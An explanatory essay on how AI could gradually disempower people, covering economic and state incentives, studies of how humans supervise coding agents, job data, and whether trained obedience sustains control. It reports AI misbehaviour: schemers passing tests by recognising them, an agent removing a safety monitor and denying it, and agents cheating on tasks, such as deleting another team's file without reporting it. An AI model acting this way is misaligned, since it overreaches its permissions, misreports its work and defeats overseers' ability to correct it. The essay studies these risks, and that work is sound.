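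Governments that depend on taxing their citizens have a reason to keep them productive by providing schools, roads and courts. *Rentier states* get most of their income from natural resources, so they have less reason to do this. Saudi Arabia, for example, does not tax its citizens' wages and has never held an election for its national government. Another paper titled *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process, similarly argues that a state will lose its incentive to look after its people once it gets most of its revenue from taxing AI.

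The same paper lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Venezuela has had severe poverty in recent years, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments spend heavily on their citizens. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and pay. He did not need his subjects' taxes, but he had reason to fear a revolt. Kulveit and his colleagues expect that AI-run security forces could prevent a revolution. If so, a ruler would not have to spend money to placate his subjects either.

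Norway is the hopeful case. It was a long-established democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is, which supports the view that democratic institutions can last through inertia. But most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, so their government has always needed them, as every government has needed its people. Kulveit and his colleagues say that the effect of human participation is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

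Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter much. In 2012, presidential candidate Mitt Romney complained about the 47 percent of Americans who paid no federal income tax, but they could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks governments are limited by how people could respond to bad treatment, such as by striking or rebelling, and above all by the risk that people might not be around to do the work. If he is right, rentier states are a poor model of what AI would do, because AI would remove the need for people's work as well as their taxes.

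The people who run a state could also lose effective control of it. Kulveit and his colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. These politicians would keep their formal authority, much as the shipping owner does.

### Moving the problem elsewhere

Suppose AI does nearly all paid work, and a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every adult $30,000 a year. People can again buy what they need, but their whole income now comes from a government that does not need their taxes. Before, workers who opposed the government still had wages it did not pay. If AI has also replaced soldiers and officials, voting is almost the only influence people have left.

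Alaska already makes a small payment of this kind. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money, which cut the dividend to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld his veto the next year. Even so, the dividend has lasted more than forty years, largely because it is popular and politicians fear the voters. If people depended entirely on such an income, their votes would have to protect it in the same way.

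The companies funding these payments would have good reason to campaign against them, and plenty of money to do so. Kulveit and his colleagues expect such companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Protecting the payments would then require protecting elections and the press from AI-made persuasion. A problem that began with wages would have spread to the state and then to culture, and each remedy would work only if some other system were still accountable to people.

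The *Position* paper on token taxes urges governments to pass the tax early, before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. The timing seems right. But the tax would make government revenue depend on AI instead of on workers, and the paper says this shift is how governments lose those reasons.

### Losing a share and losing a livelihood

The British lords who lost their power but kept their fortunes are an example of *relative disempowerment*. Kulveit and his colleagues contrast this with *absolute disempowerment*, in which people lose the means to meet their basic needs. A Saudi citizen with a subsidised house and no say in government is only relatively disempowered.

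Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment as people's shrinking share of wealth buys less and less land. Suppose people need a tenth of the world's farmland to feed themselves. They start with 90 percent of all wealth, and their share shrinks by 2 percent a year. If every owner, human or not, spends the same fraction of its wealth on land, people can no longer afford enough after about 109 years, however rich they have become in other ways. Hungry people would spend more of their wealth on land. If they spent ten times the fraction that AI-run companies did, they could afford enough for about 218 years. A law that reserved farmland for people would solve the problem for as long as people could enforce it.

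Kulveit and his colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need a substantial part of the world's resources to flourish. Extinction is much less certain than the loss of influence, because it requires that AI systems or AI-run companies compete with people for the same scarce resources, and that no law or bargain protects the small share people need to survive.

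### How a shipping company hands over its decisions

The shipping company that runs entirely on AI once had several hundred people in its offices. Suppose that it and one rival each charged $100 to carry a container and spent $97 doing so. Of the $97, $2 went to people who checked and approved whatever the AI systems proposed.

The owner began by giving her staff AI assistants, because they let planners quote a price in an hour instead of a day. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. It warns that such teams could win through speed even if their work expressed different values from that of people working unaided. The planners used to avoid a port where dockers often got hurt, but nobody had told the assistants to avoid it, so the ships began to call there.

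Then the rival stopped checking. Its costs fell to $95, and it cut its price to $99. The owner had to match that price or lose her customers. She could keep her checkers and make $2 a container, or let them go and make $4, so she let them go. The two companies kept undercutting each other until the price reached $98 and each made $3 a container, as before. Both owners had given up their check on the AI systems and gained nothing, while their customers paid $2 less per container.

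Ten years later, nobody at the company had ever planned a voyage by hand. Bringing back the checkers would have cost far more than $2 a container, because she would have had to train them from scratch. Her insurer had noticed that claims were more common on voyages where a person had overruled the software, and began to charge more for ships where people could do so. Her bank would finance only ships with the cheaper policy. Kulveit and his colleagues foresee this attitude spreading to governments, which might come to see human decision-making as inefficient or as a security risk.

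By the time the owner wanted her fleet to avoid a port because of forced labour, giving the order would have put her insurance and loans at risk. She had made every decision herself, and each was sensible given what her rival, her insurer and her bank had already done. She kept her formal authority throughout because of inertia, but competition made it increasingly risky to use.

How fast this happens depends on the market. Cargo customers will switch companies to save a dollar. If they were loyal, and the rival gained only some extra profit to reinvest, the pressure would be much weaker. For example, a company that grows by 5 percent a year takes about 36 years to become twice as large as one that started at the same size and grows by 3 percent a year.

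It also depends on how many competitors there are. The two shipping owners could have agreed to keep their checkers, at no cost to either, but a third company might then have undercut them both. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that only a few countries and a few companies lead in AI, and that perhaps dozens of people control them. These people deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and have strong selfish reasons not to lose control. The essay finds the theory more convincing in a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting the models.

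The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a related objection in the discussion under Kulveit's LessWrong post. He argued that shareholders and board members want to keep their power and will vote for arrangements that let them, which requires no coordination. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that an organisation that gives people hours or weeks to consider a decision will lose to one whose AI systems decide in seconds. On this view, the leaders who survive will be those who care most about staying in office and who feel powerful even while they hand decisions over. Kulveit added that chief executives and prime ministers already serve their institutions more than they direct them.

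These replies are persuasive about crowded markets like shipping, but less so about two governments and five laboratories. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that all people could lose power even if AI systems did what their makers intended, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human influence as a single number between 0 and 1, and acknowledges that this number doesn't show how the influence is divided among people. If a few hundred people kept most of it, the conclusion of the turning point argument would still hold for almost everyone alive, though not for humanity as a whole.

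### Whether people would resist

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a different gradual route, which ends in collapse. It contrasts *decisive* risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity's prospects, with *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock. In its scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In Kulveit's account, by contrast, companies and governments might work better than ever, but for purposes other than people's. Kasirzadeh's scenario does not require AI to be as capable as people, and nothing takes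 over the control that people lose, so it gives the turning point argument little direct support.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts leave out the people who would fight back. The feedback in these accounts, he says, only makes matters worse, but feedback can also restrain a process, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. If automation put millions of people out of work, they might strike, sabotage data centres or elect a government that restricted it, and automation would slow down.

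Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, blames this omission on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. He prefers an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People in different places may decide differently. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Communist Party tightly controls how companies in China use AI, so he doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way.

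His historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Parliament responded to the Luddites by making frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and the textile machines spread. The courts sent hundreds of the Swing rioters to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

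Jedlička sees the start of something similar in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to spoil AI training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The workers at risk now are often highly skilled and may organise better than farm labourers did. He imagines two camps forming, one of people whose living depends on the AI industry and one of people who have lost their jobs or their independence to it. Fear of what is coming might be enough to set them against each other. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the mere expectation of superhuman AI, which changes how people develop or govern AI before any such system exists. A forecast of disempowerment could then turn out to be wrong because it alarmed people into action.

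Jedlička's criticism fits Kulveit's account better than Kasirzadeh's. Her scenario includes citizens resisting surveillance, as well as protests and riots. But the resistance leads governments to watch people more closely, and the riots deepen the crisis. Her diagram allows for temporary recoveries within an overall decline, so Jedlička is right that nothing in the scenario pushes back successfully for long.

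Kulveit and his colleagues ask why people would not notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Their main answer is that pressure in one system spreads to the others. People might try to use the state to protect their economic power, but companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of that money on changing laws and opinions, which will increase their profits further. AI could also give states far more influence over what people believe and do, which would make it harder for people to organise. They add that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

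This explains why one shipping company cannot hold out alone, and perhaps why one country cannot. Japan kept most Western traders out for over two centuries, until warships forced it to open its ports. But a law that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of obeying it, and the paper does not show that people could not pass one. A co-author conceded on LessWrong that the main question is how hard it is to coordinate, and that people might be fine if it is easy.

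The answer also works much better against late resistance than against early resistance. The Hollywood writers' 148-day strike won limits on the use of AI because the studios needed scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve nothing. The crowd in Bucharest in 1989 succeeded because the army changed sides, and an automated army might never do that. Most of the restraints Jedlička describes depend on people being needed, so they will probably weaken once AI takes over most work.

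*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. But people can respond only if they recognise the problem while they still have some leverage. They will certainly notice losing their jobs, but losing control of decisions is harder to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces this loss might happen through small changes that nobody detects until people have already given up their authority. A protest movement could therefore win generous payments for everyone who had lost a job, but leave AI systems in charge of the companies and ministries that made the payments.

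Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow Kulveit's account for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them. He does not estimate how strong resistance would be or when it would come. His critique is a much stronger argument against Mowshowitz's view that disempowerment will happen by default than against the possibility that it could happen at all.

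### Remedies without a plan

Besides measuring human influence, Kulveit and his colleagues propose limiting AI's influence. Governments could tax AI revenue progressively and give the money to people, require human oversight of important decisions, and restrict what AI systems may own. Social norms could favour human judgement over AI that acts with too little accountability.

Mowshowitz supports the tax but thinks companies could easily disguise where their income came from once people worked mostly under AI direction. He expects little from human oversight if the overseers do not understand the decisions, know that the AI decides better, and are likely to lose their jobs if they slow it down. The shipping owner's checkers were in roughly that position. He also doubts that governments could coordinate to limit the use of AI, which involves almost every company in the world, if they cannot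 coordinate to pause its development, which involves a few laboratories.

A second group of proposals would strengthen human influence directly. These include faster and more representative democratic procedures, rules requiring AI output to be understandable to people, better forecasting and bargaining tools, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. Of these, delegates suit a competitive world best because they do not slow anything down. A delegate could read the four hundred pages of objections that the shipping owner receives and tell her which were sound. She would still have to trust it, since she could not check its assessment any better than she could check the objections.

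Kulveit and his colleagues also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people, companies and AI systems in line with human values. They do not think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would be enough. They suggest drawing on systems ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. This is the only proposal that directly addresses how a remedy in one system strains another, but it is also the least developed, since they name fields to draw on but no policy.

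"Gradual Disempowerment" admits that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that it has no convincing picture of a society in which people keep meaningful influence alongside highly capable AI. A co-author wrote under Kulveit's post that he had spent two years asking people at the major AI laboratories, including founders, for details of a good future after AGI, and had heard almost nothing beyond solving alignment and avoiding an arms race.

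## Whether human influence is already falling

Nobody has a plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but people could try to find out whether it has begun. For the economy, Kulveit and his colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the share of widely consumed content made mainly by people. For politics, they suggest tracking how complex laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them, and how much courts, ministries and security forces rely on AI.

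Hardly anyone seems to collect these figures yet, and some would be difficult to define. National accounts divide income between workers and owners, so they record income from an AI system as its owner's profit. Counting the decisions AI makes is even harder. The shipping owner approved each step that led her company to stop listening to her, so a survey would have recorded all of those decisions as human.

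### Wages and spending

Kulveit and his colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at around 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70 percent. They take this to mean that the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Consumer spending was still about 68 percent of GDP in 2025, but labour's share has been less steady than they suggest. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming, it fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 54 percent in late 2025. Most of that fall came before ChatGPT existed, so a further fall would not by itself be evidence that AI was the cause.

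Both figures measure dependence better than control. A manager who does nothing but approve requests still draws a salary, which counts towards labour's share. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every adult an income, labour's share could drop to 5 percent while consumer spending stayed at 70 percent. And if people owned obedient robots and told them what to make, labour's share could fall to zero without anyone losing control.

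### Conversations with a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* looks at individuals instead. Its four authors, who include two of Kulveit's co-authors and two Anthropic researchers, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask an AI to write her response to a plan to clear it, then submit a comment that does not express her view.

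The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude models rate that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating for beliefs meant, for instance, that the chatbot had confirmed a delusion. A severe rating for actions meant that the user was handing over decisions across many parts of life. When checked against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one level. That is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale, since a "severe" rating would pass even if a person had chosen "moderate".

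Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for handing over moral judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

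The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they had acted in a way they regretted, often by sending a message the AI had drafted. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

In half a million older conversations that users had rated, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The study could not establish why. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Surveys of user satisfaction would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of disempowerment.

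The study covers one company's chatbot and cannot track people across conversations. It also measures something narrower than the loss of control that the turning point argument is about. It does not count deference or the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. The shipping owner could have accurate beliefs, sound values and software aligned with them, and still be unable to overrule the software. By contrast, a man who lets Claude write his love letters has given up very little influence outside his own life.

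### People who supervise agents

Records of how people supervise AI agents come closer to measuring effective control, because these people have the formal authority to refuse. Most of the data are about programming, which accounts for nearly half of what agents do through Anthropic's developer interface. A coding agent typically asks for permission before running a command.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something went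 wrong.

That is a sensible way to supervise a capable assistant if people really are watching. Across the wider range of agents that Anthropic's customers build, a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of actions. The figure was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, so people were less involved where mistakes are harder to spot. Claude made these classifications too, and they don't measure how closely anyone was paying attention.

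Later figures suggest that many people were not reading permission requests carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of them. This could mean that nearly all the requests are harmless or that nobody reads them. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent, almost the same as the 100 percent approved by someone who never looked.

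Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer would. Even so, most of them did not use their full authority to stop the command.

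An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default in place of human approval. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe, but pointed out that the check still missed 11 percent. The change is a small example of how people can lose a role for good reasons, since they did the job badly and a machine did it better without interrupting them. Users can still switch the approval requests back on, and they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. People seem to exercise more judgement over a plan they can understand than over each command in a long series.

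Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found a similar split. About 57 percent watched their agents' output and stepped in when needed, but 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. So did 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Only 20 percent kept logs of what their agents did or audited them. An agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code would not reveal these actions.

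Knowing the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less. The survey relied on self-reports and did not aim for a representative sample.

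People did not check everything in the past either. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in the average project, 34.5 percent of agent-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) went in without any human review, compared with 30.5 percent of human-written ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that AI alone reviewed 58 percent of the agent-written changes that got a review, and 53 percent of the human-written ones. People may also have looked at some of these changes without leaving a comment.

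Some maintainers are stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that someone other than the change's author approved 35 percent of agents' changes and 53 percent of people's. In the five projects it compared, 41 percent of agents' changes and 80 percent of people's were eventually accepted. These maintainers still have effective control over what enters their programs, whatever happens on the developers' own machines.

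The number of checks is a poor guide to their quality. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects, such as faulty refund logic. Participants did better in the second round, apparently because they chose better checks and understood the results, not because they checked more often. Some saw evidence that revealed a defect and still failed to act on it.

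### Fewer jobs for the young

Employment has attracted much more research than oversight. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Since

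0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

employment in the exposed group was about 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

Companies mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT's release, and it is smaller in national surveys.

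Other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other companies. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

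None of this amounts to widespread job loss. In the American payroll study, employment grew by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. That figure may overstate growth, because the study covers only companies that existed throughout the period, and these grew faster than the economy as a whole. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

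Even if AI caused the whole fall in hiring, this would be weak evidence that people were losing control. An employer who hires three graduates instead of ten is still deciding whom to hire and what they should do. The other seven lost an opportunity mainly because of decisions other people made. Hiring can also collapse without machines gaining any authority, as it did in the recession of 2009.

A fall in hiring matters more if it shows that the economy needs people less. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, found that employment in computer programming had fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States while the value the industry produced had risen, as would be expected if the industry needed its workers less. But each remaining programmer might now be harder to replace, in which case a strike by a few of them would do more damage than before. To learn whether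 workers have lost bargaining power, researchers would need to know how much a strike costs an employer.

Oversight could also weaken after a delay. Senior programmers and lawyers learned to recognise bad work by doing junior jobs for years. If companies stop filling those jobs, the shortage of people who can catch an AI system's mistakes may not appear in employment figures until the 2030s.

### Votes against data centres

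In local ballots on 3 November 2026, Americans voted against data centres, showing that they could still refuse something the AI industry wanted.

These votes support Jedlička's view that people push back when technology threatens them, and are evidence against the idea that the industry's money already decides local elections. But most voters were rejecting a building near their homes, and a company that loses in one town can try the next. The votes therefore gave people effective control over land use and much less over AI. They worked because data centres need land, water and electricity, which local people can withhold. A town that voted to keep AI out of its bank's lending decisions would find the result much harder to enforce.

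### How to tell control from inertia

Most of these measures could look healthy after people had lost effective control. Late Merovingian kings still received ambassadors after they had lost real power, so a count of those visits would have made them look like busy rulers. In the same way, people could go on holding elections, signing contracts and approving 97 percent of requests through inertia alone. The measures could also look alarming while people remained in charge. For example, an experienced programmer might stop approving each command because she has found a better way to supervise.

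The experiment with the paid testers suggests it would be better to create situations where someone ought to object. Auditors could plant a false entry in the monthly summary the shipping owner reads, or a clearly bad recommendation in the advice a minister receives, and record how often anyone notices. A falling detection rate would be a warning even if the number of reviews stayed the same.

To test whether people can still act on the problems they notice, companies and ministries could hold drills in which they pick a decision at random, order its reversal, and record whether the change happens in time and what it costs. Suppose it cost the shipping owner $10,000 to move her fleet away from a port in one year and $1 million five years later, after her insurer and her bank had changed their terms. The drill would show that her effective control was disappearing even though her formal authority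 had not changed.

Researchers could also study disagreements between officials and AI, much as Gilens and Page compared what American majorities wanted with the policies they got. Officials would write down their decision before seeing the AI's advice, and researchers would count how often they changed it. Frequent changes may only mean that the advice is good, but they are a bad sign if officials accept deliberately bad advice just as readily.

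What happens after the data centre votes will show how much control the voters had. They had less than the results suggested if the companies build the same capacity a few miles away or state governments overrule the towns, and more if construction slows across the country.

Drills and planted errors cost money, so regulators would probably have to require them of every competitor at once, and to start while people can still recognize a correct answer.

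## Whether AI trained to obey would be a firmer support

Drills and planted errors help people test whether they can still overrule AI systems that mislead or resist them. AI developers hope to prevent this behavior by training AI to support human control. If they succeed, step 3 is false, because obedient AI, as well as inertia, would sustain human control after parity. More capable AI might strengthen that control, since it would be better at carrying out people's orders and at stopping anyone who interfered.

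### Is obedience a kind of inertia?

Suppose the shipping owner orders her fleet to avoid a port, and the software complies. It might do so because banks, courts and other companies' software all treat her as the owner, so ignoring her would cause trouble. This is inertia, so step 4 applies, and the software would stop deferring to her if the others did. Or it might comply to avoid being replaced. Her control then depends on her catching disobedience, which gets harder as the software becomes more capable than she is.

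The software might also comply because it aims to carry out her wishes. Its obedience would then be a separate support for her authority. She would again have a capability advantage, as she did when she hired the best human lawyers and auditors, and anyone who wanted to cheat her would have to outwit the software. Step 4 would not apply, because it is about authority without such an advantage.

This kind of obedience could still be lost over time. Companies replace their models often, and someone has to train obedience into each new one. AI companies plan to use AI for this work too, according to 80,000 Hours' summary of its 2026 interview with Cotra. Suppose each generation of AI trains the next, and each time there is a 1 percent chance that the aim of obeying people disappears without anyone noticing. The chance that it survives *n* generations is

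0.99ⁿ,

which falls below one half after 69 generations, or 23 years if a new one arrives every four months. If people caught and repaired nine in ten of these failures, it would take about 231 years. The numbers are invented, but they show what replaces step 4 if obedience is a separate support. Human control would last as long as people could keep checking that the training had worked.

### When AI gains power, do people lose it?

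If the training fails, AI systems may have aims of their own. Bales, a philosopher, examines what would follow. He assumes that AI systems seek a great deal of power, get it and do not care whether people flourish, and asks whether people must then lose power. (He doubts that AI will seek power insatiably, but thinks the possibility deserves study.)

Bales argues that people don't necessarily lose power when AI gains it, and that assuming they do confuses two meanings of the word. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, while *power-to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more, but so can the patients. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to seek power-to, which AI could gain without people losing anything.

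Bales distinguishes three things they could lose:

- Under *domination*, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent and the coach uses it for their benefit.
- Under *incapacitation*, people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form friendships.
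- Under *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

The turning point argument is mainly about disenfranchisement.

AI systems could cause these losses by taking control of people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off. Bales points out that this requires AI of middling ability. Weak AI could not control people, and extremely capable AI would gain little from their work and have little to fear from them. He calls the range between the "Goldilocks zone", and says it may not exist. Force would also have to work better for the AI than trade. People would probably fight back with whatever AI they still controlled, and they might find allies among rival AI systems, so an AI might do better to pay them.

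AI systems could also disempower people without controlling anyone, by taking resources that people need or by making the world less habitable. This could happen even if people were neither useful nor threatening to the systems. How much people would lose depends largely on the scope of the systems' goals. A program that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs very few resources, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more.

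In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources and AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. He counts this as disenfranchisement, because people have no say in most of what civilisation does. But the turning point argument is about control of the Earth, which people might keep in this scenario.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people, have very broad goals and pursue power without limit. He thinks the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative, and he leaves the question open. This counts against the view that losing the human advantage would by itself determine what happens next. His analysis is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, because he sets aside cases where nobody seizes power.

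One of Bales's points also applies to obedient AI. Some philosophers hold that one party dominates another whenever it *could* control the other illegitimately, even if it never does. Bales thinks people would plausibly be dominated in this sense by highly capable AI that ran their armies and economies. The shipping owner has effective control as long as her software obeys, but if it could disobey her at any time, she needs some way of knowing that it won't.

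### The heir who has to hire an adult

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, explained why this is difficult to know by comparing training AI to hiring. She later discussed the example in an interview, *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*. In the example, an eight-year-old heir needs to hire an adult to run his company and look after him. He cannot see résumés or check references, so he has to rely on a job interview or work trial that he designs himself. Because he is so rich, many people apply, for all sorts of reasons.

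Cotra calls the applicants saints, sycophants and schemers. Saints want what is best for the eight-year-old, sycophants want to please him now, whatever happens later, and schemers want to use his company for their own purposes. All three types can give him the answers he hopes to hear.

If the boy hires a schemer, he may never find out. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Richard Ngo on how AI assistants could give their users biased information and take on more and more responsibility until they effectively controlled large corporations.

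How much the boy learns from an interview depends on how much more often loyal applicants pass it than disloyal ones:

odds of loyalty after passing = odds before × (pass rate of the loyal ÷ pass rate of the disloyal).

Suppose one applicant in five is loyal, and 95 percent of loyal applicants and 90 percent of the others pass the boy's test. Of 1,000 applicants, 190 loyal and 720 disloyal ones pass, so an applicant who passes has only a 21 percent chance of being loyal. To be 99 percent sure, the boy would need a test that loyal applicants were 396 times as likely to pass as the others. Nine tests would be enough if loyal applicants were twice as likely to pass each one, since 2⁹ is 512, but only if the tests were independent. They wouldn't be independent if a disloyal applicant could tell when the boy was testing him, because he would then behave well in all nine.

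The check works only if disloyal applicants cannot tell a test from a real chance to steal, or if the boy can find out why they act as they do. He could also get help from an adult he trusts, but he would have to find one first.

AI developers have several advantages over the boy. They shape their models through training, can run the same model thousands of times in situations they invent, and can often read some of its reasoning. But these advantages may not last. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* warns that methods that work on current AI may fail on systems vastly more capable than people, because nobody has experience with such systems.

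In the same interview, Cotra suggests a precaution that does not depend on finding a loyal applicant. People could use one AI to make plans and another to carry them out, and pass on only the plans they understand. The boy could accept a proposal for a new factory from an adviser he did not trust, as long as he could see for himself why it was a good idea. But he would have to reject any plan too clever for him to understand, and a rival who accepted such plans might drive him out of business.

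### What models do now

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec now has five values, and OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. The others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

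Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, welcomes a new section that requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that oversight has failed. A model that thinks a user is making a mistake should warn the user but leave the decision to them. Software that followed these rules would tell the shipping owner what avoiding the port would cost and then, if she insisted, avoid it. She would have effective control even though she could not have answered four hundred pages of objections.

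The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Independent tests show how much models differ. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with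 others from its tests reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
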